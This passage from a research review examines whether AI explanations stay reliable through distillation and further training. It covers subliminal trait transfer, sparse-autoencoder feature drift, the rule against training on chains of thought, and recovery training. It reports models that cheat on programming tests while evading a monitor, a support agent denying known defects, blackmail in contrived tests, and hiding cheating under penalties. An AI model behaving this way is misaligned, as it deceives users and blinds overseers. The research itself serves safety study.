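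The most favourable evidence comes from *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' answers before and after they wrote their reasoning. Students distilled from DeepSeek's R1 changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The students seemed to depend heavily on their written reasoning. However, they were also much less certain before they reasoned, perhaps because they had rarely been trained to answer immediately. When a planted cue changed the answer, two of the smaller students often wrote reasoning that led towards the cued option without acknowledging the cue.

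Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared different models, so their results can't show what distillation changed. Young's survey of hint tests doesn't help much either, because none of its 12 reasoning models was purely distilled. But its keyword searches found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and only 28.6% of the final answers. Training a student only on its teacher's answers would therefore give it far fewer examples of a model acknowledging what influenced it.

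No published study appears to have given the same hint tests to a teacher and to its student before and after distillation. Such a study is possible because DeepSeek has released R1 as an open model, several of R1's students started from public base models, and the hints and scoring methods already exist. A researcher would also need to alter the reasoning to tell a student like A from one like B.

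Tests that work on other models may need recalibrating for students. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) examined a yes-or-no signal based on how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. The signal appeared in 56.3% of one ordinary model's solutions to grade-school problems but in only 1.3% of those by a student of R1. A graded version of the signal still predicted which answers were correct.

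### Copying attention maps

Attention maps are another kind of explanation that a student can copy, and here too the student's maps can match the teacher's while its computation differs. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained a new network to classify images while matching the attention weights of a teacher that had learned to reconstruct images. The new network reached 85.7% accuracy, the same as fine-tuning the teacher, whereas training from scratch without the maps gave 83.0%.

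The student still had to learn what to compute at each position, and its internal features differed significantly from the teacher's. Two networks can therefore take different information from the same part of an image. Someone who had established what a high weight meant in the teacher would have to check it again in the student.

A student's attention can also become more similar to its teacher's when the student copies only text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger model's solutions, then compared which sentences received the most attention in each model. On mathematics problems, one measure of agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Most of the agreement existed before distillation, so it may reflect the text more than anything the student learned from the larger model.

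### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that doesn't mention the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to owls. They then train the student, a copy of the same original model that wasn't told it loves owls, on the numbers. Afterwards, the student tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. Code and written reasoning can transmit traits in the same way.

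Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to the instruction shifting the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift by imitating those numbers, and if it has the same internal directions as the teacher, the shift also makes it like owls more. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

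Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its responses when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

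In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found the effect in a small model without LoRA. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in a control group did. Between two different architectures, 14% did, by much smaller margins.

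Their on-policy experiments are the most troubling for anyone who hopes to detect a transmitted preference by reading the training data. The student wrote all the text it trained on, and a filter removed text that mentioned the animal, so the preference could come only from the teacher's probabilities. This method transmitted preferences more consistently than training on lists of numbers did, and with less training.

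### Why removing bad examples may not help

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, reports a similar problem in larger models. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, and varied which model wrote the responses. When a stronger Gemini model wrote them, the student often doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the responses came from the open Olmo 3 model's training data.

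They then looked for the responses that caused these behaviours. In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with the other responses removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, replacing Gemini's responses to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This may be because replacements show the student how to behave differently, while deletions leave it to generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses.

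Google DeepMind counted the result as evidence against subliminal learning, partly because the teacher and student had different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer between such models, which weakens that argument. Milder examples of the same behaviour, which a filter might miss, are still a simpler explanation than subliminal learning.

Neither line of research measured faithfulness. But if a teacher tends to leave certain influences out of its reasoning, deleting the worst examples may not stop the student from learning to do the same. This could matter a great deal for models such as Gemini. A companion post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than to reinforcement learning.

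### Keeping the language readable

One advantage of imitation over rewards that depend only on the answer is that it limits language drift, as Sullivan and Koller proved for supervised fine-tuning. Puduppully and colleagues also found that students keep to the form of their examples. Models trained on solutions without unnecessary steps wrote such solutions themselves, while models trained on longer ones added steps.

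After distillation, the student model in Jiang and colleagues' study wrote smoother prose but made more factual errors, so its reasoning may have become more plausible and less reliable. Training on model-generated data can also make a student model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Developers may not choose the most readable teacher. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, people rated R1's reasoning 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 for clarity and completeness, and short, rule-based explanations 4.6 to 4.9. Yet most of the student models tested were more accurate after learning from R1's reasoning, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would usually have picked the text people found hardest to follow.

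## Do sparse features keep their meaning when a model is trained further?

Researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a model once and then freeze it. If a developer trains the model further, the autoencoder's features and labels stay the same, but the model's activations change. Fitting and labelling a new autoencoder takes a lot of work, so people would like to keep using the old one. Whether that is safe depends partly on how much the features revealed about the model before the extra training. Recent tests suggest they revealed less than you would expect from examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

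### How informative are the features to begin with?

Features that an autoencoder finds in a network with random parameters can't come from the network's training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders fitted to Pythia language models of many sizes with autoencoders fitted to versions of those models with random parameters. It uses reconstruction scores and automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can describe what activates each feature. In many settings, the scores were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones.

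One likely reason is that a random network still carries information about its input. Every token enters as its own vector, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active only on the token "file", and a language model will describe that feature correctly. In a forum comment, the researcher Joseph Bloom recalls that Anthropic's autoencoder for a random model had many single-token features and looked noticeably different from autoencoders for trained models. Someone browsing the features might see a difference that doesn't show up in the average scores. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to both the name of a bridge and photographs of it is much better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "file".

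*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. One version froze the features' directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. When the model ran on this autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations, its predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained autoencoder. When the directions could move a little from their starting values, the results were about as good as with full training and sometimes better. When five features were used to predict a concept, the frozen versions were only 3–8% behind the fully trained autoencoder. An autoencoder can therefore do well on standard measures even if it learned few of its directions from the model.

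Autoencoders can also learn different features from the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same Llama 3 8B activations, changing only the random starting values, just 30% of the features appeared in both runs. So if researchers fit a new autoencoder after training a model further, and it shares only 30% of its features with the old one, the model may not have changed at all.

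The disagreement between runs may be less serious than it sounds. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later study found that the features that vary between runs carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall within the same small subspaces each time. The runs may be using different but equally valid axes for the same subspaces. But an auditor's label for one of these unstable features may then describe an arbitrary choice of axes rather than a unit that the model uses.

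A sensible label doesn't guarantee that the model's answers depend on the feature either. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, studied a feature in Google's Gemma 2B chat model that responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the feature was active mainly on the correct option, A, but the model still gave A a probability above 0.99 when the researchers set the feature to zero. The model switched to C only when they forced the feature to about −20. Since the feature is never negative in normal use, this pushed the activations in the opposite direction instead of just removing the feature.

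### A return to individual neurons

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but recent work has questioned that assumption. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately between attention steps, are as sparse a basis as an autoencoder's features. They used these neurons to trace which parts of a model produce an output.

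A label for a neuron needs checking after further training, just as a label for a sparse feature does. Training may change the neuron's incoming and outgoing parameters, and what the neuron does may change with them. Neurons still have an advantage over sparse features when a model is changing, because they are part of the model. A neuron keeps its index after training, and it doesn't depend on a second network that can go out of date or on that network's random starting values.

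### From a base model to its chat version

In an encouraging early test of transfer, Farrell and colleagues applied an autoencoder fitted to the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss on about 409,000 tokens of web text by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat model, so the autoencoder worked almost as well on the chat model.

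Both increases are large, however. An added loss of 0.863 multiplies perplexity by about 2.4, so the reconstructions left out a lot in both models. Web text is also an easy test of transfer, because chat training mainly changes how a model responds to users. The average loss doesn't test whether the features' labels are accurate, either.

Their main experiment gives some evidence about labels. From the base model's autoencoder, they selected features that were common in text about bioweapons and rare in Wikipedia articles. When they forced ten of these features to negative values in the chat model, it failed many biology questions it had previously answered correctly. Forcing randomly chosen features negative at the same moments had a much weaker effect. The original directions were evidently still related to biology in the chat model, although the method also caused some errors on unrelated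 questions.

An autoencoder trained on a base model sometimes fails completely on the further-trained model. With the first-generation Gemma 2B, reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder raised the loss on the chat model's own replies from 0.32 to 19.45. Replacing the activations with zeros raised it only to 12.73, and an autoencoder fitted to the chat model raised it to 0.72. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a similar failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where the original autoencoder "effectively collapses" on a fine-tuned model's representations. Penalising changes to the representations kept the reconstruction error low, but the features could still change. Good reconstruction after training is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an old autoencoder.

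### Fine-tuning adds features, reinforcement learning reweights them

A frozen autoencoder can't identify a feature that training has created, because it has no direction for it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one list of features for several models at once. All the models read the same text. If *a*<sup>(i)</sup> is the activation vector of model *i*, the crosscoder computes

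$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{(i)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}} f + b^{(i)}$$

Each feature has a single activity but a separate direction in each model. If a feature is useful for reconstructing only one model, its direction there will be long and its directions elsewhere will be close to zero. Shi and colleagues express this as each model's share of the total length:

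$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\lVert W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}} \rVert_1}{\sum_j \lVert W^{(j)}_{\text{dec}} \rVert_1}$$

Suppose a feature's directions have lengths of 0.1 in the base model, 1.8 in a fine-tuned model and 0.1 in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's share of the total length is 0.9, so the feature is essentially specific to that model. If the three lengths were equal, each model's share would be a third.

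Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy a teacher's full solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. Most features were common to all the models. But supervised fine-tuning created many strongly model-specific features and discarded a noticeable number that the base model had used. Reinforcement learning created far fewer model-specific features and mostly changed the importance of shared ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

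The models' behaviour is consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a common-sense test before further training, 30.1% after fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model to imitate a teacher limits how far its reasoning can drift from human language, but it seems to have disturbed these models' internal features more than reinforcement learning did. A training method can therefore help keep a model's written reasoning readable while making explanations based on its internal features less reliable.

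*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a smaller effect from fine-tuning. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematical reasoning dataset mainly shifted a small subset of features. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have had less to learn. The study also used an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which is less suited than a crosscoder to finding features that exist in only one of the two models.

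The crosscoder's "mostly shared" result means that the same list of features can reconstruct both models' activations, but a feature may still work differently in each. The shares compare only the lengths of a feature's directions in the base and trained models, so a feature can count as shared even if those directions are at right angles. The crosscoder also computes each feature's activity by adding together all the models' activations, so it can report a feature as active when only one model represents the concept.

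Shi and colleagues also tested whether some features have a causal role. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features were more active on all five of their general question sets. Setting these features to zero in the trained model made it fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the set. Setting them to a high value in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% correctly.

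Those percentages probably overstate how specific the features are. The trained model had answered all of these questions correctly and the base model had answered them all incorrectly, so interference could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. If interference made the base model switch at random to one of the other three options on a four-option question, it would be right a third of the time.

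### Two measures of what survives reinforcement learning

Two other studies tracked features through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and their headline figures look quite different. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so that it could also represent directions that became important during training. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept an autoencoder from before the training and also used it to help train the model.

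| | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder fitted to | The original model and later checkpoints | The original model, on web text |
| Number of features | 12,288 | 65,536 |
| Activations compared | Last token of each prompt | Identical mathematics and programming solutions |
| What was compared | All active features | The 1,000 most often active features |
| Overlap after training | 0.716 | 94.3–97.1% |

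The first figure is a Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the two sets are the same size, a Jaccard overlap of 0.716 means that about 83% of the original features are still there. So part of the gap comes from using different measures. The rest could come from differences in the models or the training, or from one study looking only at frequent features.

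Du and colleagues found that the changes were small, gradual and concentrated near the model's output. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Those that shrank were more often about the content of the problem, such as objects and their units. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

They then took the directions that had grown and added them to the original model's activations. The share of its answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, slightly above the 53% that training had achieved. Its score for answers that were both correct and properly formatted also matched the trained model's. Much of the training's effect was evidently on how the model presented its answers. These features kept a recognisable function, because adding their directions had a similar effect to the training.

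The results for arithmetic features were less clear. Removing one set of them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. The trained model kept these features active throughout its solution, but they faded in the original model. Removing a feature and forcing it on are different interventions, so we can't compare the two effects directly. Still, someone who knew only that these features were "about arithmetic" could not have predicted either result.

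This autoencoder also left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained before training and 54% after. That small change is reassuring about the autoencoder, but the unexplained part of the activations could still have changed. The directions that training amplified matched only loosely across other autoencoder designs. Among the sparse designs, the cosine between matched directions was about 0.30, compared with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.05 for random directions.

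### What overlap among frequent features leaves out

The 94.3–97.1% figure is the most encouraging result on survival. Zhao and colleagues ran the same texts through the model before and after training, so the differences can't come from the model having written different texts. Some of the features that dropped out may also have changed little, because a feature that slips from 990th place to 1,010th leaves the set even though it is active almost as often as before.

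But the top 1,000 are only 1.5% of the autoencoder's features. They are constantly active in mathematics and programming, so a model that is still good at those subjects is likely to keep them. Safety auditors care more about rarely active features, such as one for deceiving a user. Such a feature might not activate once in a million tokens of algebra, so it could change completely without affecting this measure.

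A feature can also stay in the top 1,000 but lose its meaning. For example, it might be active on 2% of tokens before training, mostly denominators, and on a different 2% afterwards, mostly the word "so". It would still count as retained. A better measure would compare the feature's activity on each token before and after training, or have someone relabel the feature without seeing the old label. Zhao and colleagues examined what their features respond to, but only in solutions written by a base model.

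Further training could also change a feature's effect on the answer, even if the feature still responds to the same words. The autoencoder reads the activations at layer 21, and training could change every later layer. If those layers stopped using the feature's direction, the feature would no longer influence the answer. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the feature from the model before and after training and compare the effects on the output.

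After training, the average cosine between activations and their reconstructions on mathematics fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, which Zhao and colleagues call a modest decrease. A cosine of 0.957 leaves about 8% of a vector's squared length unexplained, and a cosine of 0.932 leaves about 13%, so by this measure the part that the autoencoder misses grew by roughly half in the worse of the two runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives another reason for caution, because a few very large activations can make a single direction account for most of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces that direction well can get a high score even if it reproduces the rest poorly.

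### When a direction rotates

A frozen autoencoder recognises a concept by its direction. If training turns that direction, the autoencoder may lose the concept even though the model still uses it. Suppose the original model represents a concept with strength *s* along a feature's direction, and the feature becomes active once its input exceeds a threshold *b*. If training rotates the concept by an angle θ, and nothing else is active, the feature's new activity is

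$$f = \max(0,\; s\cos\theta - b)$$

With a strength of 10 and a threshold of 4, the feature's activity is 6 before training. It falls to 4.7 after a rotation of 30 degrees, to 1 after 60 degrees and to zero after 70. A developer who used the feature to detect the concept would then conclude that the concept had disappeared, although the model represented it as strongly as before. Many newer autoencoders keep only the most active features on each token, so a weakened feature may be set to zero even sooner.

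Average reconstruction error would probably not reveal this. If the concept appears on one token in 100,000, even failing completely to reconstruct those tokens would raise the unexplained share by less than 0.001 percentage points.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake, because the rotated concept may now lie close to another feature's direction and activate that feature, whose old label would then be wrong. Training one autoencoder on all the checkpoints doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may learn separate features for the concept's old and new directions. A researcher who saw one feature fade and the other grow might then report that training had suppressed one concept and strengthened a different one. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, one tracked feature became less active on unchanged text, which could likewise mean either that the concept had weakened or that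 its direction had changed.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen autoencoders, so any difference in their features must come from the model. But that difference doesn't show whether the model has stopped using a concept or now represents it in a different direction. A crosscoder can help because it learns a separate direction for each version of the model. If researchers reported the angle between those directions as well as their lengths, readers could see how often training changes a concept's direction without removing the concept.

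### Features as a training signal

Some developers now use sparse features within training itself, not just to study it from outside, which puts direct optimization pressure on the explanation. For example, *SAEPO* (Zhao and colleagues) uses sparse features to give each token in an answer its own credit. Ordinary GRPO gives every token the same credit, so a correct solution's filler words become more likely along with its useful steps.

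For each problem, the model writes eight solutions. The frozen autoencoder turns every token's activations into features, and the method checks whether similar features appear more in the correct solutions or in the incorrect ones. If *s*<sup>+</sup> and *s*<sup>−</sup> are a token's average similarity to the other correct and incorrect solutions, its score and its final credit are

$$S_t = \rho\,(s_t^+ - s_t^-), \qquad A_t = A + \alpha\,\hat S_t$$

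Here *A* is the ordinary GRPO credit, Ŝ is the score standardised across the batch, and α, normally 2, sets the weight of Ŝ. The factor ρ is 1 when half the solutions in a group are correct and falls as the split becomes more uneven. With seven correct and one incorrect, ρ is 0.25.

On geometry problems, the features with the highest scores responded to words such as "spherical" and "volume", and those with the lowest to words such as "if" and "we". To test whether the method rewards only technical vocabulary, Zhao and colleagues made small edits to solutions by the untrained model. Introducing errors, such as changing "8 × 3 = 24" to "8 × 3 = 25", lowered the scores of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average. Correcting errors raised them by 0.16. This suggests the features contained some information about whether a step was right.

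The method also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 39.3% over three runs of Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 36.0% for ordinary GRPO. Reversing the sign of the scores in one run lowered accuracy to 25.5%, and doubling their weight in another removed almost all the benefit. Zhao and colleagues prove that the extra credit pushes the model towards higher success rates, but their proof holds only up to an error term, and they acknowledge that a higher score need not mean a higher chance of success.

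The main evidence on whether the features stayed informative is the overlap and reconstruction figures from the previous comparison, which show that the autoencoder did not fail. But Zhao and colleagues did not report the same figures for a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so we can't tell whether using the features as a signal did any harm. An overlap of 99% in that model would mean it did some harm, while 94% would mean it may have done none. They also ran the editing test only on the untrained model's solutions. Repeating it on the trained model's solutions would show whether a wrong calculation still lowers the score after training has favoured high scores for hundreds of steps.

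The method's design may limit the damage. A feature counts in a token's favor only if it is more common in correct solutions to the same problem, so there is no fixed list of good features. The calculation also treats the features as constants, so each update changes how likely tokens are but does not directly adjust the activations to improve the score. A reward for keeping one particular feature high or low would give the model a simpler target.

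Work by the interpretability company Goodfire on using features as rewards is closer to that simpler case. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath describe a proof of concept that combines reinforcement learning with probes to reduce hallucinations, which are statements a model invents. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and here it helps identify hallucinations. The episode also covers the danger of reward hacking. Balsam and McGrath's general principle is to shape training so that it does not reward the model for working against the signal. They call this not fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each parameter.

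If a probe reads the model being trained, the reward can improve because the model makes up fewer claims or because its activations change so that the probe no longer recognises made-up ones. As with mentions of cheating in a chain of thought, a developer needs an independent measure, here a fact-check, to tell the two apart.

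## Can training keep an explanation reliable, or restore it?

Mohankumar and colleagues made the attention weights of small classifiers more faithful by adding a term to the training loss. For chains of thought, however, most advice to developers has been not to apply any training to the explanation. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar and colleagues reported that training a language model to write more informative reasoning can repair much of the damage from earlier training.

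### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

The blogger thezvi stated the hands-off policy as a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025): developers should train a model on its outputs, and never on how it produced them or on what their inspection tools find. Developers need some evidence about the model that training hasn't shaped. If they penalise every chain of thought in which a monitor finds cheating, they can no longer tell from a clean one whether the cheating has stopped.

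OpenAI's 2025 experiment with such a penalty also shows why developers may be tempted to break the rule. Early in training, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. The model learned to fool the monitor only with further training, so a developer who ran a short test would see only the benefit. According to thezvi, models learn to avoid the penalty by not cheating before they learn to hide the cheating, because not cheating is easier.

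The policy means giving up that early benefit. It also rules out length penalties, so the developer has to pay for however much reasoning the model produces. Users like to read the reasoning, but a developer who shows it to them will want to train out anything unsuitable. To avoid this, thezvi suggests having a summariser pass the reasoning through unchanged unless it is unsafe to show. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called monitoring "not a silver bullet". It recommends not training chains of thought to "look nice", but only "all else equal".

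Even a developer who follows the rule perfectly can't remove all selection pressure. If developers fix each loophole in their training tasks that a monitor helps them find, the loopholes that remain will tend to be those that the model exploits without saying so. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility but had not found evidence of it. Penalties on outputs can also spill over into the reasoning, though Drori and colleagues' remedies reduce this. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this spillover has affected Claude models more than the accidental exposure of their reasoning has, because the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output and sometimes do their thinking in the output.

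Small lapses are hard to rule out as a cause of harm. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would apply to about 15 in every million training episodes. Commercial training runs are so large that this could still be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject have used. The model might stop mentioning such wishes while its scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed the same. Redwood Research put the chance that the grading had suppressed statements like these at roughly 3%, and thought that spillover and training on the outputs of earlier models could easily matter more.

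Not applying rewards to a model's reasoning also can't make the model disclose anything. Evan Hubinger warned in 2025 that people were treating this policy as a cure-all, even though a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

A model learns to write its chain of thought for its own task, and a monitor then reuses it. Anwar and colleagues compare this to reusing features in image networks. Features learned for one visual task may help a lot with a second and very little with a third, depending on whether they retain the information the new task needs.

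Developers could train a model on the monitoring task by rewarding it whenever a monitor judges it correctly. Earlier work found only limited and inconsistent gains from this, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal gives little information about how the text should change. This approach also requires developers to know in advance what to monitor for, but they most want warning of behaviour they haven't thought of. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward the model for reasoning that carries as much information as possible about its output, whatever that output is.

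The reward is their estimate of mutual information, divided by the length of the output. For each prompt, the model writes *n* chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let *p*<sub>ik</sub> be the probability that the model gives to output *i* after chain of thought *k*, and let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the length of output *i* in tokens. The reward for the *i*-th pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$ Suppose there are four chains of thought and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because knowing which text the model wrote wouldn't help anyone predict the output.

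A model could raise its average reward by making its clearest reasoning clearer. To prevent this, Anwar and colleagues cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. In a group of eight, the two most informative texts get the same reward, so the model can gain only by improving the others.

They also limit how far training may change what follows a given text. The model could otherwise earn the reward with a private code, for example by writing "I'll use a simple loop" whenever it is about to fake a result. Let π<sub>ref</sub> be the model before this training and π<sub>θ</sub> the model during it. For prompts *X*, reasoning *Z* and outputs *O*, the full objective is

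$$\max_\theta\; R_{\text{MI}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(O \mid X,Z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(O \mid X,Z)\big) \le \epsilon$$

*R*<sub>MI</sub> is the average of the capped rewards, and ε is the amount of change allowed. The chi-squared divergence grows quickly when something rare becomes common. Under its usual definition, if a faked result used to follow the sentence about a loop 1% of the time and now follows it 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.8. If the faked result now follows it 50% of the time, the divergence is about 24.

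The limit that Anwar and colleagues chose lets the model write different reasoning. Training can therefore succeed by "revelation", in which the model still cheats but says so, or by "replacement", in which it writes honest reasoning that leads to honest work. The objective does not favor either outcome. Limiting only how often the model produces each output would not have worked, because the model could fake results as often as before while changing which sentences came before them.

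How well the limit works depends on the model it starts from. If earlier training has already given a sentence a private meaning, the limit preserves that meaning too, and nothing in the reward makes the text easier for people to read.

### Repairing compressed reasoning

To test the objective, Anwar and colleagues first damaged the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by training it to be brief on hard science questions. They penalised longer answers only when all eight answers to a question were correct. The monitorability score, out of 4, was the geometric mean of a judge model's grades for coverage and legibility. Recovery training followed, with ε set to 1:

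| Test | Score before compression | After 200 steps | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, recovery training regained 56.3% of the loss, bringing the score back to about 3.66. For the worst of four chains of thought per question, it regained 60.8%. Scores from two other judge models on the same texts also improved. The gains on the other tests were smaller but still encouraging, because both the compression and the recovery training used only science questions.

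Recovery sometimes changed the answer as well as the explanation. One mathematics problem requires counting the zeros of a function between two endpoints. The compressed model treated one case as having ten zeros, like most of the others, and answered 150. After recovery training, it worked through that case, excluded the endpoints, found nine zeros and gave the correct answer, 149.

However, this is the least convincing of the recoveries. The scores had not fallen far, and simply rewarding the model for writing more worked about as well. Compression had also raised the model's length-corrected CoT controllability from 3.2% to 6.1%, and recovery training didn't bring it back down.

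### Repairing concealment

The other two models had learned to hide something. One was a small Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The other was a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that, like the models in Haskins and colleagues' study, had been trained on invented documents about monitoring. It worked as a customer-support agent and often denied product defects it knew about.

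| | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass every test | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Defects that the support agent denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The number of cheats that escaped the monitor fell from about 85 to about 17 per 100 programs. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. A version of the programming model trained only to write more, with reasoning of the same average length, still cheated 64.4% of the time, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats. The support agent's reasoning didn't get longer.

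The programming model improved mostly because honest reasoning replaced its old reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues gave the recovered model's reasoning to the old model and had it write the code, 47.6% of its programs passed every test, almost the same share as for the recovered model. The old model could already turn honest reasoning into correct code but rarely wrote such reasoning. Recovery may therefore be much harder for a model that can't do the task honestly.

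Neither model was fully repaired. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats, and the support agent still denied defects more often than before it read the documents, when it denied fewer than 1%. Without the limit on change, the support agent stopped denying defects altogether, but the programming model passed every test only 20.7% of the time and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of its honest programs.

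Anwar and colleagues also tried the objective on models they had not damaged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had a monitor read part of its reasoning and predict whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the others, while the reasoning got shorter. Although the reward was computed from the written reasoning, the model's activations also became more informative about what it would do. A probe that read them instead of the text improved from 71.4% to 80.2% on the first set.

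### Has the pressure only moved to a new measure?

The new reward trains the explanation directly, so by Goodhart's law a higher score might show only that the model has learned to score well.

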